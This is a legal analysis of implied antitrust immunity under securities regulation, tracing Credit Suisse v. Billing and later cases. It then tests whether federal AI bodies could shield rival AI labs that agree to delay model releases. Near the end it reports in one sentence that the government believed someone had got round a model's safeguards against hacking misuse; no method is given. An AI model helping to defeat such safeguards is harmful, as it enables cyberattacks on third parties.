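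Justice Byron White, writing for the four dissenters, said the rule against implied immunity had kept its force because the Court had always applied it by closely analyzing the legislation and the facts. The objection is serious because an agency may stay silent for 35 years either because it approves of a practice or because it has not examined it.

Defendants in other industries had lost cases in which an agency had power to approve an agreement but never did. In *Carnation v. Pacific Westbound Conference* (1966), the Court refused immunity to shipping lines that had not submitted their rate agreements to the Federal Maritime Commission. In *United States v. Borden* (1939), it had similarly refused immunity to milk distributors who acted without the Secretary of Agriculture's approval. The funds were in a better position than these defendants, or than competitors who keep their agreement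 secret, because they had to describe their restrictions in registration statements, so the SEC could see what it was accepting.

### Credit Suisse: the four factors

The most recent of the four cases arose from the technology boom of the late 1990s. When a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), several investment banks usually form a syndicate to underwrite it. They buy all the new shares at a discount and resell them at one agreed price. To choose that price, they ask investors how many shares they might buy, what they would pay and how long they would keep them. The industry calls this book building. Rival banks therefore agree on a price and pool information about their customers. Outside securities law, this cooperation would raise obvious antitrust concerns, but the SEC considers it essential to a successful IPO.

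In January 2002 a group of 60 investors sued ten leading banks over several hundred technology IPOs. They claimed that the banks had agreed to sell the most popular shares only to buyers who would buy more of the same shares later at rising prices (laddering), buy less attractive securities as well (tying), or pay unusually high commissions on later trades.

The trial judge dismissed the case, and the appeals court revived it. The appeals court saw no potential conflict between the two sets of laws, since nobody claimed that the SEC could force banks to tie or ladder. But the banks won in the Supreme Court's *Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC v. Billing* (2007). Justice Stephen Breyer, in an opinion that five other justices joined, identified four factors in *Gordon* and *NASD*:

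1. There is "regulatory authority under the securities law to supervise the activities in question".
2. There is "evidence that the responsible regulatory entities exercise that authority".
3. There is a resulting risk that securities and antitrust law, if both applied, would produce "conflicting guidance, requirements, duties, privileges, or standards of conduct".
4. The possible conflict affects practices squarely within "an area of financial market activity that the securities law seeks to regulate".

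| Factor | Where it came from | How it applied to the banks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority to supervise | *Gordon* (power over commissions) and *NASD* (power over fund restrictions); the SEC had no such power in *Silver* | The SEC could regulate virtually everything underwriters did |
| Exercise of that authority | *Gordon* (years of rate reviews) and *NASD* (long acceptance and active oversight) | The SEC had written detailed rules for underwriters and sued those who broke them |
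| Risk of conflicting requirements | *Gordon* (the SEC allowed what antitrust law forbade) and *NASD* (duplicative standards) | The parties disagreed |
| Conduct at the centre of the regulation | Breyer noted it as a feature of both *Gordon* and *NASD* | Joint selling of new shares is central to the securities markets |

The test starts from the principle in *Silver* that courts should reconcile the statutes if they can. *Silver* also shows what happens when the agency has no power to review the conduct. In *Credit Suisse*, three of the factors were beyond reasonable dispute, and Breyer spent most of his opinion on the remaining one, whether there was a real conflict.

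### Why immunity covered conduct the SEC had banned

The investors had a strong argument that securities law and antitrust law were compatible. The SEC prohibited laddering and tying, and on their theory antitrust law did too, so a bank could comply with both by avoiding these practices. Breyer accepted, for the sake of argument, that the SEC would continue to prohibit this conduct, but he still found the two bodies of law clearly incompatible.

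His main concern was the cooperation the SEC allowed. Before an IPO is complete, a bank may not ask a customer whether he plans to buy more shares immediately after trading begins. It may ask how many shares he would like to hold in three to six months and what he would pay for them, and the SEC encourages this question because the answer helps the bank set a price. If an investor mentions both his immediate and his long-term plans in one conversation, his lawyer could later present it as proof of laddering, while the bank could present it as ordinary book building.

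Commissions raised a similar difficulty. The SEC did not object if a bank gave shares to a customer who also bought other services from it, unless the price of those services was excessive. Breyer doubted that anyone but the SEC could confidently say what was excessive, or whether a current prohibition was likely to be permanent.

Antitrust plaintiffs could bring these questions before dozens of courts, where judges and juries without securities expertise might reach different answers on similar facts. To protect themselves from triple damages, banks would avoid useful cooperation that the SEC permits. The SEC had told the trial court that a ruling against immunity would have a "chilling effect" on lawful joint activity.

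Breyer also thought the investors had little need for antitrust law. The SEC enforced its own prohibitions, and investors could already recover damages under the securities statutes. Congress had recently made those suits harder to bring, and investors might use antitrust claims over the same conduct to get around the new requirements. The SEC also had to consider competition when it made rules, so it was already attending to the interest that antitrust law protects.

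The ruling is hard to reconcile with Goldberg's instruction to infer no more immunity than necessary. It protected banks from antitrust liability for acts that no regulator had authorised, because a court might confuse those acts with legitimate ones. Breyer answered that the risk of confusion was unusually high here, and that mistakes would be unusually harmful because the economy depends so much on IPOs. That judgement was about one market and one regulator, and it depended on the SEC having drawn a detailed line between the cooperation it wanted and the cooperation it did not. Where an agency has drawn no such line, a court has no permitted cooperation to protect from an antitrust jury.

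Breyer expressed no view on whether immunity would cover an agreement among underwriters to divide markets, which appeared to fall well outside the core of underwriting. So even a securities firm under full SEC supervision cannot assume that every agreement with a rival is immune.

### The Solicitor General's middle course

Federal agencies again disagreed in the lower courts. The SEC asked for complete immunity, while the Justice Department's Antitrust Division opposed immunity for laddering and tying. The Solicitor General, who represents the United States in the Supreme Court, proposed a compromise.

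Under his proposal, immunity would cover all joint conduct that the securities laws permitted and anything "inextricably intertwined" with it, but not forbidden conduct that a plaintiff could prove separately. The Justice Department gave the example of competitors who meet to discuss lobbying for new legislation, which is protected, and fix prices at the same meeting. The lawful discussion does not excuse the price-fixing if a court can separate the two.

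The investors' complaint did not clearly separate forbidden conduct from permitted conduct. It accused the banks in general terms of laddering, but the details described banks asking customers how many shares they might buy later and at what price, which could have been legitimate book building. The Solicitor General wanted the trial judge to make the investors set out specific facts and then decide whether their claim could stand without relying on permitted conduct. Banks that wanted broader protection could ask Congress, which could, for example, bar private suits for triple damages but still let the Justice Department sue.

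This would have stayed closer to *Silver* than the majority did. The Supreme Court rejected it because the trial judge would have had to draw the line that Breyer thought only the SEC could draw reliably. Judges would still have interpreted the same conversations differently, and banks would still have avoided cooperation that was lawful but risky. The objection is persuasive for an ambiguous conversation about future share purchases, but less so for an explicit agreement to do something the SEC prohibits, which a judge could recognise without much expertise.

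### Justices Stevens and Thomas

Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that the banks should win but saw no reason to discuss immunity. He regarded an underwriting syndicate as a joint venture that helps companies raise money and spreads the risk of overpricing. He thought its members could hardly restrain trade by agreeing on the terms of one IPO, because each new share competes with a vast number of other securities. If the banks had kept money that should have gone to the companies selling shares, they might have breached their duties to those companies, but that would not be an antitrust injury to investors. Stevens also objected to giving any weight to the cost of litigation or the chance that courts would make mistakes.

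Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because he thought the savings clauses in the securities statutes, which preserve "any and all" other remedies, plainly covered antitrust claims. He reasoned that the Sherman Act was already more than forty years old when Congress wrote the clauses. The majority replied that the government had made the same argument in *Gordon* and that the Court had necessarily rejected it by finding immunity. Thomas pointed out that none of the earlier opinions had analysed the clauses, and he saw no reason to treat the Court's silence as a precedent.

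Thomas has the stronger textual argument, but no other justice joined him. The Congressional Research Service observed that combining his view with Stevens's would produce a result like *Trinko*, in which antitrust law still applies but the plaintiffs have no valid claim under it.

### Regulated companies that lost

Two cases from other industries show how much the securities cases depended on the SEC's powers. In *Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973), an electricity company refused to connect its lines to municipal power systems. The Federal Power Commission regulated the company and could sometimes order such a connection. The Court still denied the company immunity and said that activities under an agency's jurisdiction "may be subject to scrutiny under the antitrust laws".

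The Commission's power was too limited for the Court to infer immunity. According to Israel and colleagues, the Commission could order a connection only if a company had refused to make one voluntarily and the public interest required it. Congress had largely left these arrangements to the companies, so Otter Tail's refusal was its own business decision. The Justice Department notes that the Court also found nothing in the history of the Federal Power Act to suggest that Congress meant to shield electricity companies from antitrust law.

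*National Gerimedical Hospital v. Blue Cross* (1981) is closer to the situation of companies that cooperate because they believe the government would approve. Congress had passed a health-planning law in 1974, partly to discourage unnecessary hospital building. A new hospital was built in apparent violation of the local planning scheme, and Blue Cross, a health insurer, excluded it from its insurance plan. When the hospital sued, Blue Cross argued that it had acted to further that law's policy.

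The Court allowed the antitrust claim to go ahead, even though Blue Cross may well have been right about the policy, because no government body had ordered or approved the exclusion. It declined to find a "blanket exemption" for private conduct that supports a regulatory programme. If sympathy with a federal policy were enough, a company could give itself immunity by pursuing that policy however it liked. A group of labs that refused to release a model because government testers had found it dangerous would have the same problem, unless a statute gave those testers authority over the refusal.

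### Four questions to ask about any agency

The four factors come from the securities industry, but one can ask the same questions about an agency in any other industry. The Supreme Court found all four factors present in *Credit Suisse*, so it did not have to decide whether a strong showing on three would make up for the absence of the fourth.

1. **Does a statute give the agency power to supervise this conduct?** General authority over the companies is not enough, as *Otter Tail* shows. The power must also reach the decision that the plaintiff is challenging. The SEC could change the Exchange's rules in *Silver* but could not review what the Exchange did to one dealer, and the Exchange lost.

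2. **Has the agency used that power?** Good evidence includes detailed rules, reviews of proposed agreements and enforcement against companies that disobey. Long acceptance was enough in *NASD*, where Congress had designed the system to work that way and the SEC could see the restrictions it was accepting. An agreement that the agency has never seen is much weaker.

3. **Would antitrust law interfere with what the agency requires or permits?** The clearest conflict is one in which the agency allows an agreement and antitrust law forbids it. After *Credit Suisse*, a defendant can also point to the risk that courts will mistake permitted cooperation for prohibited cooperation. But the defendant must first identify some cooperation that the agency permits or could permit under its statute.

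4. **Is the conduct at the centre of what Congress told the agency to regulate?** Setting the price of new shares is central to securities regulation, while dividing up customers probably is not, even when the same banks do both. The answer depends on the particular promise that competitors made to each other, so an agency might be well placed to supervise how companies test a product and still have little to do with an agreement about when to sell it.

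## How much regulation has been enough since 2007

After *Credit Suisse*, companies in many regulated industries argued that they too were immune from antitrust law. Weinstein (2019), in *Financial Regulation in the (Receding) Shadow of Antitrust*, reviewed a decade of lower-court decisions and found that the ruling had surprisingly little effect outside finance. Judges were more willing to infer immunity in cases about financial markets, but some defendants lost those cases too.

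Judges consider what the regulator can do about the conduct the plaintiff is challenging. The usual mistake is to argue instead from how heavily the government regulates the industry in general. It is hard to decide how broadly to describe the challenged conduct, and that choice largely determined the most important grant of immunity since 2007.

### Fees for borrowing shares

A short seller bets that a share price will fall. She borrows a share from a broker, sells it, and later buys a replacement to return. If she sells at $100 and buys back at $80, she keeps $20, less the broker's borrowing fee and other charges. Brokers charge more for scarce shares, which they may put on a "hard-to-borrow" list.

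Electronic Trading Group, a short seller, sued the large brokers that lend most of these shares. It claimed that since April 2000 they had agreed which shares to call hard to borrow, with little regard to scarcity, and had set minimum fees for them. The trial judge dismissed the antitrust claim, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *In re Short Sale Antitrust Litig* (2009), better known as *Electronic Trading Group v. Banc of America Securities*.

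Chief Judge Dennis Jacobs acknowledged that much depended on how he framed the questions. The short seller would win if he asked whether the SEC actively regulated the price of borrowed shares, but the brokers would win if he asked whether short selling was central to securities regulation. He concluded that the Supreme Court had used a different level of detail for each factor in *Credit Suisse*, so he did the same.

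| Factor | Activity the court examined | Why it favoured the brokers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct at the centre of the regulation | Short selling as a whole | Short selling helps markets set prices, and securities law regulates it |
| Authority to supervise | The brokers' role in short selling, and their borrowing fees | The SEC has broad power to make rules about short sales |
| Exercise of that authority | The brokers' role in short selling | The SEC had written rules for brokers and was reviewing the market |
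| Risk of conflicting requirements | The alleged fixing of fees | An antitrust suit might discourage conversations that the SEC permits |

The court read the SEC's authority broadly, in the brokers' favor, since none of the provisions it relied on mentioned borrowing fees. One let the SEC make rules for short sales. The short seller argued that Congress had wanted only to stop people manipulating share prices, but Jacobs found no such limit in the text. Another let the SEC permit stock exchanges to fix reasonable fees for their members' transactions. Jacobs thought this gave the SEC at least indirect power over borrowing fees.

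The evidence that the SEC used its authority also concerned the brokers' conduct more than their prices. Under Regulation SHO, which the SEC adopted in 2004, a broker must borrow a share, or have reasonable grounds to believe it can, before it accepts an order to sell that share short. The SEC was also holding a two-day discussion of share lending when the court heard the appeal. The complaint itself supported the brokers' case, since it mentioned fines for breaking the borrowing rules and an official investigation into inflated fees. Jacobs conceded that neither the regulation nor the discussion focused on fees, but he thought it was enough that the SEC was regulating what brokers did in short sales.

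Jacobs's account of the conflict is the strongest part of the opinion. To obey Regulation SHO, brokers have to find out who has shares to lend, and they may talk to one another about availability and price, but a jury could treat the same conversations as evidence of price-fixing. Jacobs thought it was asking a lot of a broker to collect exactly as much information as the rule required, "but not an iota more", under threat of triple damages.

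He also found a potential conflict, because the SEC might one day regulate borrowing fees. This is less convincing. The SEC had observed that brokers did not widely use hard-to-borrow lists, so Jacobs had to assume that the lists would become common and that the SEC would then step in. In *Gordon*, by contrast, Congress had named commission rates in the statute and the SEC had spent years reviewing them.

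The court's method may not suit other industries. Jacobs said that his choices about how broadly to define each activity would not necessarily suit other cases. He also found that all four factors favoured the brokers, so he did not decide what a court should do when some factors favour one side and some the other.

The ruling ended the federal antitrust claim before trial, which is the main practical attraction of immunity. The short seller could still bring its other claims in state court, including one that the brokers had breached their duties to it as a customer.

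Antitrust law also still applied to some conduct in share lending. In *Iowa Public Employees' Retirement v. Merrill Lynch* (2018), pension funds later accused many of the same banks of conspiring to stop the market from moving to a transparent electronic exchange. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss the suit, according to the law firm BFA (2018). Bloomberg Law's *BofA Unit Now Faces Certified Class in Stock-Loan Antitrust Suit* (2024) reported that in December 2024 she let the funds sue Bank of America's Merrill Lynch unit on behalf of a class of investors.

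A ruling that securities law barred the pension funds' claims would have ended their case much earlier. One plausible distinction is that obeying the SEC requires brokers to discuss which shares are available but does not require them to keep a rival trading platform out of business.

### Private-equity buyouts

Private-equity firms sometimes buy a company jointly, largely with borrowed money, in a "club deal". Shareholders in companies bought this way accused 17 firms of a much wider agreement, from 2003 to 2008, to divide the market. They alleged that the firms made sham bids, agreed not to bid against each other, and gave losing bidders a share of the final deal, and that shareholders therefore received less than their companies were worth.

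In *Dahl v. Bain Capital Partners, LLC* (2008), the firms argued that the SEC already supervised their buyouts because a company has to file many documents with it during a buyout. Judge Edward Harrington rejected the argument because the SEC required the parties to disclose information but did not regulate how the firms bid. The firms' own chart at the hearing showed this difference. It listed the SEC's regulation of underwriters' practices in *Credit Suisse*, but only disclosure in their own case.

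Harrington concluded that none of the four factors was met. The SEC had no power over the bidding, so it had exercised none, and there was nothing for antitrust law to conflict with. He also thought that buyouts fell outside the area securities law seeks to regulate because they are private transactions. This last point seems overstated, since the target companies had public shareholders and the deals required filings with the SEC. His distinction between requiring disclosure and controlling the conduct itself is sounder. A federal court in Washington state had drawn it earlier that year in *Pennsylvania Avenue Funds v. Borey*.

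Disclosure helped the mutual funds in *NASD*, but only because the SEC could also have made a rule against the restrictions they disclosed. If an agency cannot change a practice disclosed to it, its silence does not mean it has accepted the practice.

The private-equity firms wanted to appeal immediately, but the court refused because it saw no substantial disagreement about the law, according to Counsel Stack's *Dahl v. Bain Capital Partners, LLC*. In March 2015, after almost seven years of litigation, another judge approved settlements totalling $590.5 million, the shareholders' lawyers at Robbins Geller report in *Dahl v. Bain Cap. Partners, LLC*. The settlements do not prove that the firms colluded, but they suggest how much a failed claim of immunity can cost.

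Banks lost a similar argument in *Hinds County v. Wachovia Bank* (2010), which concerned bid-rigging and price-fixing in municipal derivatives, financial contracts that banks sell to local governments. The banks relied on the Internal Revenue Service, which had tax rules for these contracts. The judge held that the agency's authority over issuing the contracts did not extend to everything in the complaint, and that it had not regularly used its authority against collusion. The agency had also referred some allegations of bid-rigging to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which makes it hard to argue that antitrust law would interfere with the agency's work.

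In a 2014 case about credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, the defendants claimed that the Dodd-Frank Act had given them antitrust immunity by regulating these contracts. The judge held that the Act's antitrust savings clause defeated the claim, without considering the agency's record.

### Attempts outside finance

Several companies outside finance have asked trial courts to extend *Credit Suisse* to their industries. Weinstein surveys four refusals.

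| Case | Regulation the defendants relied on | Why the judge refused immunity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Energy Marketing Services v. Columbia Gas Transmission* (2009), on moving and storing natural gas | Oversight by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | There was less risk of conflict with antitrust law than under the SEC |
| *In re Western States Wholesale Natural Gas Antitrust Litigation* (2009), on the supply of natural gas | The Commodity Exchange Act | Both laws prohibited the conduct, and no expert was needed to recognise it |
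| *Churchill Downs v. Thoroughbred Horsemen's Group* (2009), on horse racing | The Interstate Horseracing Act | The Act did not clearly conflict with antitrust law |
| *In re Transpacific Passenger Air Transportation Antitrust Litigation* (2011), on air travel | Aviation agreements between governments, and Japanese law | Courts very rarely infer immunity outside securities, and the judge would not extend it so far |

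The *Western States* decision shows how limited *Credit Suisse* can be. In *Credit Suisse*, the overlap between securities law and antitrust law did not save the investors' antitrust claims, but the judge in *Western States*, a gas case, treated a similar overlap as a reason to apply both laws. Telling the alleged scheme from legitimate business took no special training, so a jury was unlikely to punish anything the regulator wanted to protect.

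A federal appeals court had taken a similar view of the Commodity Exchange Act before *Credit Suisse*. In *American Agriculture Movement v. Board of Trade*, it reversed a trial judge's ruling that the Act impliedly repealed the Sherman Act in a dispute over a commodity exchange. A federal commission with power over futures trading oversaw the exchange, but that did not protect it from the antitrust claim.

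Aviation is a useful test because few industries have stricter safety regulation. But the transpacific case was about price-fixing, and officials who certify aircraft or license pilots have no reason to approve a fare agreement. The airlines instead relied on agreements between governments about international flights, and lost. The Transportation Department also has express power to immunise airline agreements, which weakens the argument that a court should infer immunity for an agreement the department has not approved.

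The drug industry is a similar example. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medicine at all. Yet in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust challenge to a drug maker's payments to rivals that agreed to delay their cheaper versions. The companies relied mainly on a patent, not on the FDA's supervision, so the case did not directly test implied immunity. But the Court did not suggest that the FDA's power over the industry put it outside antitrust law.

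These refusals come mostly from trial courts, whose decisions do not bind other judges, but they are fairly consistent across quite different statutes. A defendant outside the securities industry will probably have to explain why its regulator resembles the SEC.

### Predicting the result in a new industry

It helps to start with the disputed agreement and then look for an agency with power over it. The defendant should be able to name the statute that grants that power. *Electronic Trading Group* is about as far as a court has stretched this requirement, since the SEC's power over borrowing fees came from general language. But the SEC at least had broad power over short sales, while in *Dahl* it had no comparable power over bidding.

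The agency must also have used its power, but actively regulating closely related conduct can be enough, as the short-selling case shows. Reading a company's filings is not enough, nor is regulating the same contract for an unrelated purpose such as tax.

Defendants can most easily persuade themselves that they have a good case on conflict with regulation, because almost any antitrust suit makes companies more cautious. In *Dahl*, the shareholders accepted that club deals were lawful, and a jury could have confused a conversation about forming one with a conversation about rigging a bid. That risk did not help the private-equity firms, because the SEC had not decided which club deals to allow. Antitrust courts distinguish lawful from unlawful cooperation all the time. The risk of error supports immunity only when a mistake would frustrate a choice that a regulator has made or has the power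 to make.

A possible future conflict can also count if the same condition is met, as it was in *Gordon*. In 2009, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit quoted an earlier decision of its own, which said that what matters is the SEC's authority to permit conduct that antitrust law would prohibit, whatever the SEC's current position. The agency must already have that authority, and the chance that Congress might grant it later is not enough.

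Suppose two drug makers are developing similar medicines and agree that neither will start selling until both have completed an extra safety trial. A claim to immunity would probably fail on the first factor. The FDA regulates both companies closely and can refuse to approve either drug, but it has no power to approve an agreement between rivals about when to launch.

The companies would have a better argument for immunity if they ran a shared safety programme for a risky drug on terms the FDA had approved under its statute. An antitrust court that condemned one of those terms would contradict the agency's decision. Even then, immunity would be far from certain, and it would not cover a private promise to keep prices up during the programme.

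### The dispute over *Credit Suisse*

Critics of *Credit Suisse* object most that it protects conduct that both securities law and antitrust law forbid. Howard Shelanski, a law professor and economist who was then a senior FTC official, thought the Court had gone beyond its earlier cases. In his view, it blocked sound antitrust claims that were consistent with securities law, merely because the conduct resembled something the SEC regulated and a later court might confuse the two.

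In testimony that Shelanski presented to a House subcommittee in 2010, the FTC warned that *Credit Suisse* and *Trinko* together had made it harder for private plaintiffs and public agencies to bring important cases in regulated industries. It also argued that the Court's worries about the cost and limited benefit of antitrust suits did not apply when the government was suing. This is a strong point about policy, since the Justice Department can consult the SEC before it files a case and does not need triple damages to make the case worthwhile. But it is hard to fit into the doctrine, because the government itself brought *NASD* and lost.

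A few months after the decision, David Meyer, a senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, made a related criticism. He found it remarkable that the Court worried so much about juries condemning harmless conduct and so little about the SEC missing harm to competition. Weinstein thinks this danger is real, because financial regulators often lack the staff and expertise to protect competition and have other priorities, such as keeping the financial system stable. They may also become too sympathetic to the large firms they regulate.

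The Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress had set up to review antitrust law, reported in April 2007, two months before the Court decided *Credit Suisse*. It wanted courts to keep implied immunity rare and to infer it only when regulation and antitrust law clearly conflict. Breyer claimed to apply that standard, but the critics think he weakened it by treating the risk of a mistaken verdict as a conflict between the laws themselves.

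Kling (2011) gives the fullest defence of *Credit Suisse* in *Securities Regulation in the Shadow of the Antitrust Laws*, denying that the decision departed from precedent. In *NASD*, the Court granted immunity for agreements fixing resale prices even though the SEC had recently asked the dealers' association to ban them. In *Gordon*, it protected fixed commissions after the SEC had decided to abolish them. Both cases count against the claim that immunity had previously required the regulator's current approval. They are weaker support for protecting laddering and tying, because the SEC had previously tolerated the practices in *Gordon* and *NASD*, while nobody claimed it had authorised the conduct investors challenged in *Credit Suisse*.

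Kling also defends the result on policy grounds. Like Breyer, he trusts the expert SEC over a lay jury and worries that mistaken verdicts would deter useful cooperation. He adds that the SEC can weigh aims other than competition. He also argues that antitrust courts are likely to award too much even when they are right about liability, partly because jury awards vary more than the SEC's penalties.

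Kling's most original argument is that narrower immunity could make the SEC more permissive. In *Credit Suisse*, for example, the SEC objected to the commissions only if they were excessive. If juries could decide what was excessive, the SEC might protect the useful arrangements by authorising all of them, including some it would rather forbid. Broad immunity lets it prohibit the worst conduct without exposing the rest to lawsuits. Kling thinks broad immunity could therefore lead to more antitrust enforcement than a narrow rule would.

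The argument assumes an agency that pays close attention and cares about competition. *Electronic Trading Group* gives some reason to doubt that assumption. The SEC had no rule on borrowing fees, and the court accepted that neither securities law nor antitrust law allowed brokers to fix them together. Immunity therefore barred private antitrust suits over a practice that the SEC had not specifically addressed.

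Commentators also disagree about how far the decision should reach. Rebarber (2011), in *Credit Suisse v. Billing*, reads it as a narrow extension of the earlier securities cases that is unlikely to spread to other industries, even closely regulated ones. The refusals in gas, horse racing and air travel are consistent with that prediction.

A victory for the defenders would help a company in another industry less than it might expect. The broad rule that Kling favours would bar antitrust suits whenever the SEC has jurisdiction over an activity and is actively reviewing its merits. If a court applied the same rule to another agency, the company would still need a regulator with power over the disputed activity and evidence that the regulator was examining it.

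## Testing the federal AI bodies against the four factors

A lab that asked a court to infer immunity could point to five sources of federal supervision. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Commerce Department's export controls both rest on Acts of Congress. The other three are newer and have a weaker legal basis: the government's model-testing centre, an executive order on frontier models that President Trump signed in June 2026, and a "Super Intelligence Force" that he announced in October. For each, the lab would need to show that there is a statutory power over the disputed agreement, that the power has been used, that there is a conflict with antitrust law, and that the conduct is central to what Congress wanted regulated.

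### CAISI and its testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate companies. The Biden administration set up the centre as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Congress has not given it power to demand access to a model or to stop a lab from releasing one, so it relies on labs agreeing to testing.

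Under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST would "receive access to major new models" before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Each agreement was between one lab and the government, so the labs did not need antitrust immunity to sign. The antitrust problem arises only if labs promise one another what they will do with the test results.

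OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 shows how uncertain CAISI's position can look from outside. In June 2026 the administration pressed OpenAI to give early access only to customers the government had approved. CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had received a green light for a wide launch. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

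A plaintiff could quote that statement against a lab that claimed CAISI supervised it, because the White House had denied such supervision. In *Gordon*, the brokers could show that the SEC had power to decide whether they were allowed to fix commissions and at what level.

The other factors do not help the lab either. CAISI has used its technical skill, but it has no regulatory power. It neither requires nor approves agreements between labs, so an antitrust court could not contradict it by condemning one. Its work is also some distance from the subject of the pause agreement, because it measures what a model can do and does not decide when rivals may sell it. Three labs that agreed to hold back models because of CAISI's findings would be in the same position as Blue Cross in *National Gerimedical*.

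### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs a group of agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also asks the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials and the developer would choose those partners together.

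Section 3(c) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that these provisions cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the order did not give the government the ability to stop a company from launching a product.

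A president can use an executive order to direct how agencies use their existing powers, but not to give them a new power over private companies. Trump did not claim to do so. He cited his authority under the Constitution and "the laws of the United States" without naming any statute about AI. The order would therefore fail the first question even without section 3(c).

There is also little supervision for a court to protect. In *Credit Suisse*, Justice Breyer worried that juries would blur the detailed line the SEC had drawn between cooperation it wanted and cooperation it banned. The NSA's line is classified, and it separates powerful models from less powerful ones, not lawful agreements from unlawful ones. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models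 meet it, with no outside check. She also points out that nobody has published criteria for choosing trusted partners. She is concerned about the credibility of the assessments, but the same secrecy would make it hard for a lab to prove what officials had allowed.

The order's stated policy also undercuts any claim of conflict. Trump wrote that his administration would work with industry to ensure that the best and most secure technology "is deployed rapidly". A court that stopped labs from agreeing to delay their models would hardly frustrate that policy.

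The order is also narrower than a typical safety agreement. Its classified tests measure cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a pause prompted by concerns about biological weapons or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack.

Section 2(d) of the order comes closer to the data pool. It tells the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with willing companies. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute patches. Labs could use it to exchange some of the information they would put in the pool, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may already exempt that exchange from antitrust law. But the order does not expand the exemption and could not preserve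 it if Congress let the Act lapse.

Trump included a standard clause stating that the order creates no right or benefit enforceable against the United States "or any other person", so a lab would struggle to use the order against a customer who sued. The arrangement is also easy to undo. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on some large training runs and share safety-test results, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

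### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October 2026. Its name follows his instruction that federal officials say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it with FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The four report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

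The Force coordinates federal policy and consults companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Its members must also write a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Force meets none of the four factors because its members have no statute to administer together and no rules to enforce.

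The committee's leaders bring their own agencies' powers with them, as a lab might point out, but joining a committee does not expand those powers. Clayton oversees intelligence agencies, Michael oversees military research and Kupor deals with federal employees. Only Ferguson leads an agency with enforcement powers over ordinary companies, and he has publicly expressed doubt about the labs' request. Mondaq quotes his remark that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies might use both to keep out rivals.

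The Justice Department created a similarly named body, the Super Intelligence Task Force, on 5 November. Stanley Woodward, who also heads the Antitrust Division, leads it with Stephen Weiss. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, its job is to protect American AI from foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraud. It was set up to pursue wrongdoers, not to approve agreements among competitors, though a lab may still find it useful to know Woodward.

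### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC has much stronger legal powers. Under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, it can act against unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices. If a lab lied about its safety testing, the FTC could order it to stop. It might also treat a reckless release as unfair if it could show that the release caused consumers substantial injury, that they could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that the benefits did not outweigh it.

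These powers apply to most of the economy. They do not make the FTC a sector regulator for AI or let it approve an agreement between rival developers. The FTC's position is closest to that of the Federal Power Commission in *Otter Tail*, which regulated the company but had only limited control over the decision in dispute.

The FTC's own statute also rules out immunity at the first check. Section 5 provides that no FTC order shall "relieve or absolve" anyone from liability under the antitrust acts, and a later section provides that nothing in the statute alters or repeals those acts. Suppose the FTC investigated lab A for releasing an unsafe model and ordered it to test future models more carefully. A would have to obey, but if it then agreed with labs B and C on when to release those models, the order would give it no immunity. The FTC could bring the antitrust case itself, because the agreement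 might be an unfair method of competition.

### The order that withdrew Claude Fable 5

A federal agency forced two frontier models off the market in 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter directing it to stop all foreign nationals from using its new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The restriction applied inside the United States as well as abroad and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it removed both models for everyone.

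The government believed that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed that this justified a recall, but the company complied. It had seen the technique find only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The department lifted the controls less than three weeks later, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

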